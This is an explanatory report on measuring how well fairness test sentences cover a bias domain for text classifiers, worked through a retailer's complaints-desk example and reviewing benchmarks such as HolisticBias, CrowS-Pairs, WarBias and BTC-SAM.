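# Measuring whether a set of test sentences covers a bias domain in fairness testing of text classifiers

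## What it means for test sentences to cover a bias

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, usually with a score, to a piece of text. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the sentiment analysis programs that companies use to sort customer messages into positive and negative ones. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from example texts instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they can learn prejudices from those texts. Fairness testing looks for such prejudices by running the classifier on sentences that differ only in the social group they mention and checking whether the output changes. If it changes, the tester has a reason to investigate. If it stays the same, how far that result holds beyond the test sentences depends on how well they represent the situations in which a bias could appear.

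### Test cases, failures and detection rates

Suppose a retailer runs a classifier on messages to its complaints desk. The classifier scores each message from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive) and labels everything below 0.5 as negative. A tester wants to know whether the religion of a person mentioned in a message affects the score, so they write "The Christian assistant sneered at my coat", then the same sentence with "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Sikh". The scores are 0.34, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.18, respectively.

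The four religious words are identity terms, words or phrases that mark a person as a member of a social group. The four sentences form one test case, which is a sentence written once for each group compared, with everything else kept the same as far as possible.

Whether this test case fails depends on how the tester defines failure. All four sentences get the label "negative", so the classifier passes by label alone, but the scores differ by up to 0.23. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual condition as |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ, where f is the classifier, a and a′ are two inputs that should count as alike, and τ is a threshold that the tester picks to suit the inputs and the model. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025), which generates test sentences for these same four religious groups among others, treats a gap above 0.2 as significant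 and cites an earlier proposal of 0.05. At 0.2, the coat sentence fails because of the gap between "Christian" and "Muslim". A tester who had compared only "Christian" and "Sikh" would have seen a gap of 0.16, which passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.05. A test case therefore fails if the label changes between groups or the score changes by more than the chosen threshold.

The detection rate is the share of test cases that fail. Kardkovács and colleagues average it over several models:

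$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_k}{k \times n}$$

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of test cases, and f₁ to f_k are the numbers of test cases that fail on each model. If 6 of 30 test cases fail on one classifier and 3 of the same 30 fail on another, the detection rate is 9/60, or 15%.

A bias domain is the range of groups, topics, wordings and contexts in which a given kind of bias could appear when a classifier is used. For the retailer's complaints desk, the example used from here on, the tester lists four groups (Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Sikh), five topics (work, money, family, dress, worship), three sentence forms (active, passive, reported speech) and two sentiments (negative, positive), which makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. A test case that includes all four groups accounts for four combinations, so 30 test cases would account for all 120,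 provided that every sentence made sense for every group.

### Why code coverage does not carry over

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. For example, a program might refuse a refund if an order is more than 30 days old and grant it otherwise. A test with a ten-day-old order runs only the second of these two branches. Branch coverage, the share of branches that the tests run, is then 50%. Statement coverage is the share of individual statements that the tests run. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, since the intended limit might have been 28 days. But tests that never run the refusal branch cannot reveal a fault in it, so coverage is useful for finding the parts of a program that are untested.

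A neural classifier's code has no separate branch for sentences about Sikh people or complaints about clothes. The classifier turns the words of any sentence into numbers and puts them through the same sequence of multiplications and additions. Every sentence therefore runs all of the code, and any prejudice the classifier has lies in its learned numbers. Pei and colleagues measured both code coverage and neuron activation in *DeepXplore* (2017), on three neural networks for each of five datasets. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough for 100% code coverage of every network. The same inputs activated at most about a third of the neurons, the network's small computing units, and no more than 1.5% in the networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

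Pei and colleagues proposed the share of activated neurons as a replacement for code coverage. For language models, it has not worked well for the purpose that matters most here, finding inputs that cause errors. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that such measures mostly track simple diversity in a test set, and that inputs that cause errors add only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with mere noise. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a classifier, such as the part that forwards a message to the right department.

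### Three numbers that testers confuse

In this report, coverage means the share of a written-down domain that at least one valid test case reaches. Calculating it requires a list of what the domain contains, which provides the denominator. A diversity score measures how much the sentences differ from one another and needs no such list. The detection rate concerns only failures, and it depends on the classifier as much as on the sentences.

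The three can differ completely. Suppose the retailer's classifier has one flaw: its scores differ by more than 0.2 between religious groups whenever the topic is dress, and never otherwise. Three testers who do not know this each write a test set.

The first writes "The Sikh assistant sneered at my coat" and varies the garment ten times. The second collects ten long, colourful complaints about refused refunds, all negative and in the active voice, each in a different person's style. The third writes one plain sentence for each combination of topic, form and sentiment, such as "The Sikh assistant mocked my coat", "My coat was mocked by the Sikh assistant" and "My friend said that the Sikh assistant mocked my coat". The positive versions use "praised", and the other topics replace "coat" with "work", "budget", "family" or "prayer". All three write every sentence for all four groups. The number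 of distinct words in each set gives a rough diversity score.

| Test set | Test cases | Distinct words | Coverage | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten garments | 10 | 19 | 4 of 120 (3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Ten refund stories | 10 | about 130 | 4 of 120 (3%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| One plain sentence per situation | 30 | 19 | 120 of 120 (100%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

The garment set has a detection rate of 100%, but all ten of its detections are of the same problem. Kardkovács and colleagues make the same point about real test sets: a detection rate doesn't measure how independent the failures are, and a set of near-identical sentences can score well. The refund stories have by far the richest language, but a biased classifier would have passed them. The plain set's detection rate of 20% does not make it a worse test set than the garment set. It uses exactly as many distinct words but covers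 every combination on the list, and its failures show the tester that the classifier's problem is with dress, in all three sentence forms and both sentiments.

The plain set has one bland sentence for each combination on the list, so it covers the list fully. It will still miss a bias that appears only when a sentence is sarcastic or mentions a particular garment, because neither sarcasm nor that garment is on the list.

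### A large test set that is narrow

The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) present in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, is a well-known example of a test set that is large but not broad. It contains 8,640 English sentences for testing gender and race bias, all generated from eleven templates, which are sentences with slots that a program fills from word lists. Seven templates have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The person slot takes 60 values: 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, and 20 phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". The emotion slot takes 20 values, so each of these templates yields 1,200 sentences, and the seven together yield 8,400. The other four templates have no emotion word and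 yield 60 sentences each.

Kardkovács and colleagues counted 135 distinct words in the corpus. Eighty of these must be the first names and emotion words that fill the slots, which leaves about 55 for everything else, including "mom" and "dad". The only neutral situations are being in the market, talking to the writer yesterday, going to the local school and having two children. No template uses the passive voice. There are also far fewer comparisons than sentences. For race, Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the scores over the twenty names for each racial group, which reduced 8,640 sentences to 144 pairs of scores per system.

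Even a test set this narrow can reveal bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the corpus on 219 submissions to a 2018 competition in which systems rated the emotional intensity of tweets. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the submissions gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. Among the submissions with a significant difference, the average difference was small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though single pairs of sentences differed by as much as 0.34.

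The corpus is much less useful for showing that a system is unbiased. On the task of rating anger, 12 of 46 submissions showed no significant gender difference over the whole corpus, but 43 of 46 showed none on the four neutral templates alone. A tester who had written only those four would have cleared nearly every system. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that this is partly because the neutral templates give only 44 gender comparisons, against 1,584 for the full corpus, which makes the test weaker. The average score differences on the neutral sentences were, if anything, larger, so the bias was still there, but the smaller set could not establish it. Similarly, a system that shows no bias on the full corpus could still be biased in the thousands of situations the corpus leaves out. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote that it was not meant to be comprehensive and planned to add professions,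 countries and further races and genders.

Some evidence suggests that models are more biased in the areas testers neglect. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares kinds of bias across seven large language models and finds more stereotyping where fewer published benchmarks exist. Linguistic bias, with one benchmark, had a stereotype score of 0.711, while religious bias, with four, had 0.581, the closest to neutral. This is a correlation, and the paper names other likely causes, including training data that centre on the West. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that untested areas resemble tested ones.

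### When is a fairness test sufficient?

In software testing, an adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a test set is sufficient, such as requiring the tests to execute every branch. Soremekun and colleagues surveyed 164 papers on fairness in software and found no work on the adequacy of fairness tests. They left three questions open: when testing is sufficient, how to avoid redundant test cases, and whether anything besides the number of violations found can indicate that a tester has done enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers. They considered borrowing line, branch or neuron coverage, but noted that no empirical evidence supports any of them as a measure of how well a test set detects unfairness.

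Chen and colleagues' claim of "no work" holds for text but is a little too strong in general. *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (2021) had already proposed criteria for images, based on the neurons that respond to group membership, and Chen and colleagues describe the tool elsewhere in their survey. They also list a method that samples inputs by combinations of values, which is the idea behind pairwise coverage.

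Practice was no more advanced. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build AI systems at a South American software company. The literature lists an adequacy check as one of eight steps in fairness testing, but the interviewees described a process that was mostly ad hoc and iterative.

Several proposals have appeared since the surveys. *Contexts Matter* (2024) distinguishes the percentage of discriminatory cases among the generated inputs from an adequacy metric, such as neuron activation or diversity, used to decide when to stop testing. In preliminary results, guiding the search by an adequacy metric improved the discovery of fairness bugs by up to about 20% over guiding it directly by the discriminatory cases. *GenFair* (2025) uses equivalence partitioning, which divides the possible inputs into classes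 that should behave alike and draws tests from each. *BiAxisBias* (2026) holds 200 statements fixed, 20 for each of ten categories of bias, and varies the task, the role given to the model, the perspective and the sentiment. It explicitly assumes that these four factors stand in for coverage. It varies one factor at a time from a common baseline, so most combinations of factors never occur.

In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) propose the closest thing to a coverage figure for text. They agree that statement and branch coverage do not apply to fairness, and define "bias coverage" as the extent to which a set of prompts captures diverse expressions of bias. They then measure how varied the words are, assuming that more varied prompts will trigger more kinds of biased response. In this report's terms, that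 is a diversity score, and the ten refund stories would do well on it. Their system starts from a list of 1,508 stereotypes drawn from an existing dataset, but the score measures the wording of the prompts and would not reveal a stereotype missing from the list.

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*. They argue that no single metric can settle whether a fairness test is adequate. They call fairness a "contextual adequacy goal" and want the communities a system affects to help decide what the test cases are, what counts as a failure and when testing is enough. Their reasons are partly practical. If the test data leave out a dialect, no test will show that a classifier misreads the people who speak it. If testers take the majority group's results as the standard, every difference looks like a deficiency in the minority.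 They also expect communities to disagree, and regard such conflicts as part of the testing. The work is a position paper, with no experiment and no procedure for deciding when to stop testing.

The objection still applies to the complaints desk. The tester's four groups leave out Hindus, Buddhists and people with no religion. A Sikh customer might well say that "dress" is too coarse a topic and that turbans need their own entry. Coverage of 120 out of 120 would not reveal any of these problems. But they seem to be problems with the list more than with measuring coverage against it. Once the people concerned have had their say about what belongs in the domain, they can check by arithmetic what share of it a test set covers. A diversity score would be harder for them to check, because it comes with no list in which they could notice that turbans are missing.

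## Writing down the bias domain

A tester calculates coverage against a written list with five parts: the type of bias, the groups to compare, the identity terms that mark each group, the topics on which the classifier might treat the groups differently, and the contexts in which people use the classifier. For the complaints desk, the tester has chosen one type of bias (religion), four groups and five topics. The three sentence forms and two sentiments describe part of the context.

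The tester still needs several identity terms for each group. Every sentence so far has used the words "Christian", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Sikh", but a customer might write "the man in the turban" or give a surname such as Singh. A classifier could score sentences containing "Sikh" fairly but score those containing "the man in the turban" harshly.

Each topic also needs a list of concept terms, which are the words for traits, jobs, objects or activities that a stereotype links to a group. Under "dress", the tester might list "coat", "headscarf", "kippah" and "turban". If the tester counts only topics, a sentence about a coat covers dress, and the test set can reach 100% coverage without mentioning a turban. Counting concept terms avoids this, because the same sentence then covers only one of the four terms under dress.

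The context also has a gap, because all the sentences are about shop assistants, while customers also mention their own religion ("As a Sikh customer, I was ignored") or another shopper's. Adding the person's role (assistant, customer writing the message, or other shopper) to the list would triple the domain to 360 combinations and cut the plain test set's coverage from 100% to 33%. The tester decides to test only messages about assistants for now and records that decision next to the list.

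### HolisticBias and CrowS-Pairs

Most testers can start from a published list of identity terms. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presents HolisticBias, one of the largest. It has 594 terms, called descriptors, on 13 axes such as ability, age, body type, nationality, religion and socioeconomic class. A program combines each descriptor with a noun, as in "Catholic grandmother", and puts the result into 26 templates, such as "What do you think about [plural noun phrase]?". With about 30 nouns, this yields 459,758 sentences.

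The team first brainstormed terms for each axis. For each term, they then checked its 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which places words with similar uses close together, and its synonyms and antonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. They kept the relevant words. Finally, they invited members of the groups to comment and add terms from their own experience. More than two dozen people took part, including specialists in racial justice and the language of disability, and members of Black, Latinx, Asian American and LGBTQ+ communities.

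Testing with the long list exposed biases that a test of gender and race alone would have missed. BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot, replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who introduced himself as an autistic dad. A classifier for offensive messages tended to flag simple self-descriptions that contained "gay" or "with a limb difference". Smith and colleagues also argue that without a list, testers cannot be sure they have included everyone and cannot answer for how they divided people into groups.

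The HolisticBias paper acknowledges that many terms are "certainly missing" from its list of descriptors. The list covers only US English, has only a handful of nationalities and the most basic terms for race and ethnicity, and doesn't include pairs of descriptors, such as "homeless and disabled". A bigger problem for the complaints desk is that HolisticBias has no concept terms. "Sikh" is one of the descriptors, but the templates have no slot for a job, a habit or a garment. The retailer's classifier, whose only flaw concerns dress, would therefore pass on all 459,758 sentences.

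Successors to HolisticBias have added languages and sentences more than identity terms. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) uses 118 descriptors and three templates, which professional linguists translated into 50 languages. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) uses 514 descriptors, 28 templates and 64 nouns to make about 6 million sentences in eight languages, thirteen times as many sentences as HolisticBias from 80 fewer descriptors. Some of the growth comes from grammar. For example, "deaf" needs four forms in Spanish (sordo, sorda, sordos, sordas). The descriptors in both papers come from HolisticBias, so a group missing from that list is likely to be missing in every language.

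For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected stereotypes instead of identity terms. They asked paid online workers in the United States to write a sentence that expresses or contradicts a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and then a second sentence that changes only the group. One pair is "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and "People who live in mansions are alcoholics". After other workers checked the pairs, 1,508 remained in nine categories, including 516 for race, 105 for religion and 60 for disability.

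Unlike HolisticBias, these pairs include sentences that link a group to a job, a habit or a crime. But their selection depended on what came to the writers' minds. In pilots, Nangia and colleagues got examples in all nine categories only if they paid a bonus for writing about four different ones. The name Jamal, which appeared in an example in the instructions, turned up 17 times in the finished dataset. Some pairs are also faulty as tests, which matters when a tester counts valid cases. More basically, the writers did not work through a list of stereotypes, so nobody can calculate what share of American stereotypes about Jewish people the 105 religion pairs contain. Nangia and colleagues write that the biases in the dataset are not exhaustive and are specific to the United States.

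### What each source tends to miss

A tester can draw on five kinds of source, and each is better for some parts of the list than for others.

| Source | What it offers the complaints desk | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Types of bias, such as religion | Groups outside the legal categories; topics |
| Published inventories | Long lists of identity terms or stereotypes | Stereotypes from other countries |
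| Members of the groups | Topics from experience, such as turbans | People whom organisers cannot reach; unflattering stereotypes about the speaker's own group |
| Logs of past messages | Customers' actual wording | Groups and topics that rarely come up |
| Language models | A first draft of topics within minutes | Local knowledge; differences between similar groups |

The nine categories in CrowS-Pairs are a shortened version of the legally protected categories of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the rules against workplace discrimination. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) point out that such lists leave out veterans and people displaced by war within their own country. Neither group is small in Ukraine, where 3.9 million people, or 12.5% of the population, were internally displaced in mid-2026. They tested six language models in Ukrainian,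 and four preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one of the two groups, a bias that a tester using only the legal categories would not have looked for.

Published inventories are quick to borrow, but they reflect the assumptions of the place they come from. In *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) measured how well an American list of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people fits the Netherlands. They translated 177 stereotypes into Dutch, dropped six for linguistic reasons, and asked 43 Dutch LGBTQ+ people whether the remaining 171 were recognisable in their country. The survey confirmed 145, and Beuk and Spanakis dropped the other 26 (about 15%) as irrelevant. Participants also described stereotypes missing from the American list, such as having blue hair or constantly changing pronouns, which led to 22 additions, or 13% of the final list. Irrelevant entries make the domain look larger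 than it is, and coverage looks better than it is when the inventory leaves stereotypes out.

Asking members of the groups can change a list much more than that. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) collected 3,534 stereotypes in telephone interviews with 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The interviewers asked each person for 10 to 15 stereotypes, with no more than three about any one identity term. The Swahili part of the collection shares only four identity terms with SeeGULL Multilingual, an earlier resource that includes Kenyan Swahili, and SAFARI introduces 168 new ones. SAFARI also contains 128 stereotypes that mention witchcraft, black magic or similar practices, a topic few American testers would think of. These mostly concern ethnic groups, such as the Ewe in Ghana and the Kamba in Kenya.

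Who takes part depends on how the organisers recruit. *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, recruited through social media and personal contacts. Most were city dwellers with good internet access, and only about a dozen represented Senegal. A language model later helped expand the collection to more than 5,000 pairs, but this added no views from the villages that the survey had not reached. Telephone interviews reach further, though Verma and colleagues say theirs may still have missed people in remote areas without a reliable connection. Their sample also leaves out many smaller ethnic groups.

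Another weakness of community collections is that participants tend to name the same famous stereotypes, and the organisers cannot tell what is still missing. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* by showing each participant associations that others had already entered, preferably about the participant's own country or a neighbouring one, and asking for new ones. Eighty-three people from 15 countries, mostly in Latin America, produced 4,789 associations between a nationality and an attribute. In an automatic comparison of meanings, 29.74% of the attributes in LACES had no counterpart in five other collections, compared with 14.33% for CrowS-Pairs.

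The method finds new material, but not all of it is useful for fairness testing. Food is the largest topic in LACES, with 792 associations, while negative traits account for only 338, or 7%. A link between Chile and piscola, a mixed drink, may be new to the published lists, but it is unlikely to reveal an unfair classifier.

Ivetta and colleagues also found signs that people are reluctant to confirm negative stereotypes about themselves. Participants rated how well known each association was in their region, from 1 to 5. For their own nationality, positive attributes averaged 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, the two averages were almost the same, at 3.53 and 3.43. If Sikh customers at the complaints desk are similarly reluctant, a tester who interviews only them may hear too little about the worst stereotypes, and should also ask staff and other customers.

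Logs of past messages avoid this reluctance, because nobody wrote them for a survey. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, describe natural text as the source closest to everyday language, but warn that it may already contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or from the text. This is less of a problem for a tester who is only drawing up a list, since prejudiced messages show which topics belong on it. A more serious problem is that logs contain too few messages about rare cases to show which topics come up in them. If one message in 20,000 mentions a Sikh person and the desk receives 40,000 messages a year, a year of logs will contain about two such messages.

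### Letting a language model draft the list

BTC-SAM, the test generator by Kardkovács and colleagues, is meant for testers who know little about the groups concerned. The tester enters the number of topics, a type of bias and the names of the groups, for example "5 [religion] [Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Sikh]". For this input, a language model proposes five topics and, for each topic, one concept term per group. Its prompt contains instructions to choose unrelated topics and not to repeat concept terms, along with a few examples to imitate. One example has the topic "professions", with "banker" for Jewish, "doctor" for Christian and "engineer" for Muslim. The tester can run this step many times, and repeated topics and terms are removed.

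Next, the model writes a sentence for a group and a concept term, rewrites it for the other groups, and produces variants with different wording, different sentence structures and additional ideas. Between 78% and 93% of the first sentences were positive, so the prompt for different wording specifies two variants that keep the sentiment and two that reverse it. Without that correction, the test set would contain few of the negative messages that a complaints desk mostly receives.

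For religion, the model suggested places of worship and head coverings: a beanie for Christians, a kippah for Jews, a turban for Sikhs and a kufi for Muslims. The tester's five topics do not mention the turban. The beanie is less convincing, but the prompt requires a concept term for every group, even where no stereotype exists. The model also sometimes connected Ramadan and Eid with Sikhs, although both belong to Islam. A tester who uses the tool because they know little about the groups is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

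The length of the list also depends on the model. Across seven types of bias, BTC-SAM produced 341 concept terms with ChatGPT-3.5 and 174 with Llama-3-8B, partly because ChatGPT-3.5 also produced about twice as many test cases. Still, covering 90% of one list would be quite different from covering 90% of the other. Both models are now old. A current one would probably make fewer factual errors, but it would still have no natural point at which to stop adding topics.

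Ivetta and colleagues argue that lists from language models mostly repeat what is in their training data and miss what communities know. Their comparison gives this some support. SeeGULL is a collection that language models generated and people from many regions checked. Its share of unique attributes was 19.63%, lower than that of LACES or the other community collection in the comparison (27.78%), but higher than that of CrowS-Pairs.

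A tester who wants to calculate coverage should also save the topics. Kardkovács and colleagues use them only to keep the concept terms varied, and no later step of BTC-SAM uses them. Without the topics, a tester can count the concept terms but can't see which areas they come from.

### Content validity

A good list needs content validity, a term from measurement theory, which developed largely from psychological and educational testing. Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent everything the test is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam that contains only addition has poor content validity, even if every question is clear and correct.

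The usual way to assess it is to ask a panel of experts. Each expert rates every item, for example as essential, useful or unnecessary. The American psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple summary in 1975, the content validity ratio:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all do, 0 if half do, and negative if fewer than half do. If nine of ten experts call "dress" an essential topic for the complaints desk, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8.

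Such ratings apply only to items already on the list. All ten panel members might rate all five topics as essential and still have a sixth in mind. The tester therefore has to ask separately what is missing.

The Dutch survey did both, with members of the affected groups as the experts. Participants rated the translated stereotypes and then added their own. Beuk and Spanakis kept every stereotype that at least 30% of those with an opinion recognised, so some entries on the final list would have a negative ratio if recognition counted as "essential". A low threshold seems sensible for a bias domain, because a classifier can learn a prejudice that most people have never encountered, and an unnecessary test case does less harm than a missed bias. The ratings are rough, since only six to nine people judged each stereotype. If seven people had an opinion, at least three (43%) had to recognise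 a stereotype for it to be kept, because two (29%) fell just short of the threshold. The 22 additions needed even less support, since a report from one person was enough.

WarBias is closer to what measurement theory requires, because Makovska and colleagues drew up the list of claims before they produced the sentences. The list contains 120 claims, 74 about veterans and 46 about displaced people, in 27 categories such as employment and housing. A typical claim is that displaced people damage rented homes. Of the 120 claims, 111 come directly from research or monitoring reports, eight adapt a finding from such a source, and one came from feedback. Two outside sociologists who specialize in veterans and displacement reviewed the list.

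Each of the 1,007 sets of test sentences in WarBias belongs to one claim, so a reader can check which claims the test covers. Makovska and colleagues were responding to Blodgett and colleagues, who found that well-known bias tests offered little analysis of coverage and weighted every item equally regardless of harm. Human judges therefore also rated the severity of each claim. A tester could use these ratings to report coverage of the most harmful claims separately, so that many mild claims don't make up for a missing serious one.

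Two reviewers are a small panel, and the reports behind the claims may have the same gaps. Makovska and colleagues also state that their coverage depends on the list and does not show how common each stereotype is in the population.

### Raising coverage by shortening the list

Coverage is a fraction, so a tester can raise it by adding test cases or by removing entries from the list. Suppose a tester writes 24 plain test cases, one for each combination of form and sentiment on work, money, family and worship, but none on dress. Each case includes all four groups, so they cover 96 of the 120 combinations, or 80%. Short of time, the tester decides that dress is part of worship and deletes it as a separate topic, which raises coverage to 100%.

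| List of topics | Combinations | Covered by the same 24 test cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five topics | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| Without dress | 96 | 96 | 100% |
| Original five plus turbans | 144 | 96 | 67% |

Coverage has risen to 100% without any new sentences. The tester also reports no failures, because the classifier's only flaw is with dress. Another tester, who takes the Sikh customer's advice and adds turbans as a topic, has a better list but reports 67% coverage for the same test cases.

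Removing an entry can be legitimate. Beuk and Spanakis had good reason to drop stereotypes that Dutch people did not recognise. Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded descriptors that were specific to the United States ("Cuban-American"), rare ("affianced") or always insulting ("trailer trash"). They published these reasons, so a tester who disagrees with one can put the terms back. The last reason, for example, is more doubtful for a complaints desk, where customers do insult people.

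It is safest to finalize the list before writing any sentences and, if it changes later, to report coverage on both the old and new versions. The list also needs a date or version number. Smith and colleagues invite additions to HolisticBias, which grew from 459,758 sentences to more than 472,000 within a year.

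## Counting the combinations that valid test cases reach

Once the list is final, the tester can write sentences, discard any invalid test cases and count the combinations that the rest reach. A test case is valid if all its sentences make sense, refer to the intended groups and match one another in everything except the group. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from something other than the group, and equal scores might hide a bias.

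### Removing invalid test cases

Kardkovács and colleagues found that the most common error in the sentences BTC-SAM generated, affecting 15.85% of test cases, was that the sentences were not proper counterparts, because they were identical or one of them contained something false. For example, a sentence about a Christian teacher at a Sunday school became one about a Muslim teacher at a "Friday school", which is not a recognised equivalent. In another test case, a Christian athlete trains for a basketball tournament, a Jewish one for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim one for a kabaddi tournament. If the scores differ, the tester cannot tell whether the religion or the sport caused the difference.

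Some errors came from words with several meanings. When the language model was asked for sentences about straight people, it wrote about a cousin who "went straight to the court after school" to play basketball. Other sentences were grammatical but unnatural, such as one in which a volleyball coach admires "the straight player" for her sporting talent and tomboy style. People rarely mention that someone is straight, so a classifier might react to the odd wording.

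A program can catch many of these errors. If BTC-SAM's version of a sentence for another group is the same as the original, there was no identity term to replace and the test case can be removed. This filtering removed 1,279 test cases, or 17.61%. Two members of the team then read the remaining sentences independently, and this check removed 635 more. The paper gives the total as 2,248, although the two figures add up to 1,914. Kardkovács and colleagues cite a removal rate of 37.9% for BiasTestGPT, an earlier generator.

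Some cases are still doubtful. The sample failures in Kardkovács and colleagues' paper include a pair of sentences in which a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is praise, so a sentiment classifier could score the two sentences differently without any prejudice about disability.

Sentences written by people have similar problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues audited four bias benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs. One pair in CrowS-Pairs matches the stereotype that Asians cannot drive because of the shape of their eyes with the same claim about white people, for whom the supposed reason makes no sense. Kardkovács and colleagues conclude from the audit that annotators have their own biases and make errors, so a benchmark sometimes tests its annotators instead of the model.

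At the complaints desk, a test case can also be valid for only some groups. Suppose a language model writes about an assistant who was away for a religious festival, using Easter in the Christian version, Passover in the Jewish version and, as BTC-SAM sometimes did, Eid in both the Muslim and Sikh versions. The tester can replace Eid with the Sikh festival Vaisakhi in the Sikh version, or delete that version and count three combinations instead of four. Such mistakes are probably more common for groups that the language model's training data covers less well, so filtering may remove the most test cases from groups that already had few. It is also best to check validity before running the classifier, because a tester who already knows the scores may check the failures more closely than the passes.

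### Single values, pairs and full combinations

The tester can now count at three levels of detail. Each part of the list that can vary, such as the topic, is a factor, and each entry under it is a value. If there are n factors, and factor i has cᵢ values, then:

$$\text{single-value coverage} = \frac{V}{\sum_i c_i} \qquad \text{pairwise coverage} = \frac{P}{\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j} \qquad \text{full coverage} = \frac{K}{\prod_i c_i}$$

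In the valid test cases, V is the number of different values, P is the number of different pairs of values from two factors, and K is the number of different complete combinations. The tester subtracts impossible combinations from the denominator.

At the complaints desk, every test case includes all four religious groups, so the tester can leave the groups out of the count for now. The five topics, three sentence forms and two sentiments give 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 values and 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 complete combinations. They also give 31 pairs: 15 of a topic and a form, 10 of a topic and a sentiment, and 6 of a form and a sentiment.

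Suppose a tester writes ten test cases, one for each combination of topic and sentiment, all in the active voice. They reach all 10 topic-sentiment pairs, but only 5 of the 15 topic-form pairs and 2 of the 6 form-sentiment pairs. Pairwise coverage is therefore 17 out of 31, and full coverage is 10 out of 30.

Another tester starts from a negative, active sentence about work and changes one factor at a time, as BiAxisBias does with its prompts. The resulting eight test cases reach every value, but they reach no more pairs of values than the ten active sentences do. For example, none of the eight is a passive sentence about dress.

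With 15 well-chosen test cases, a tester can reach every pair:

| Topic | Active | Passive | Reported speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | negative | positive | negative |
| Money | positive | negative | positive |
| Family | negative | negative | positive |
| Dress | negative | positive | negative |
| Worship | positive | negative | positive |

Each topic appears in all three forms, and each topic and each form appears with both sentiments. At least 15 test cases are needed, because each contains only one of the 15 pairs of a topic and a form.

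| Test set | Test cases | Single values | Pairs | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences only | 10 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| One change at a time | 8 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Every pair | 15 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 31 of 31 (100%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Every combination | 30 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 31 of 31 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

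Whether pairs are enough depends on the classifier's flaw. The flaw from the earlier example, which affects every sentence about dress, would make three of the 15 test cases fail. If the flaw affected only passive sentences about dress, one test case would fail. If it affected only those that are also negative, no test case would fail, because the set's only passive sentence about dress is positive. The ten active sentences would find the first flaw and miss the other two.

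With only 30 combinations, the tester may as well write all of them. Pairwise coverage becomes more useful as the number of combinations grows. If the tester replaces each topic with four concept terms and adds the three roles that a person can have, there are 20 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 possible test cases, or 1,440 sentences, but 60 test cases are enough to reach all 181 pairs. Running 1,440 sentences through a classifier takes little time, but someone also has to check that they are valid.

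### Finding the largest gaps

A percentage does not show where the gaps are, and a list of every missing combination can be too long to read. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) present a method that reports only the most general gaps. They designed it for databases used to train classifiers, but it also works for test sets.

The method describes parts of the domain with patterns. A pattern gives a value for some factors and an X for those that can take any value. For instance, (dress, passive, X) matches every passive sentence about dress, whether positive or negative. A pattern's coverage is the number of items that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if this number is below a chosen threshold. An uncovered pattern is maximal if changing any one of its values to X gives a covered pattern.

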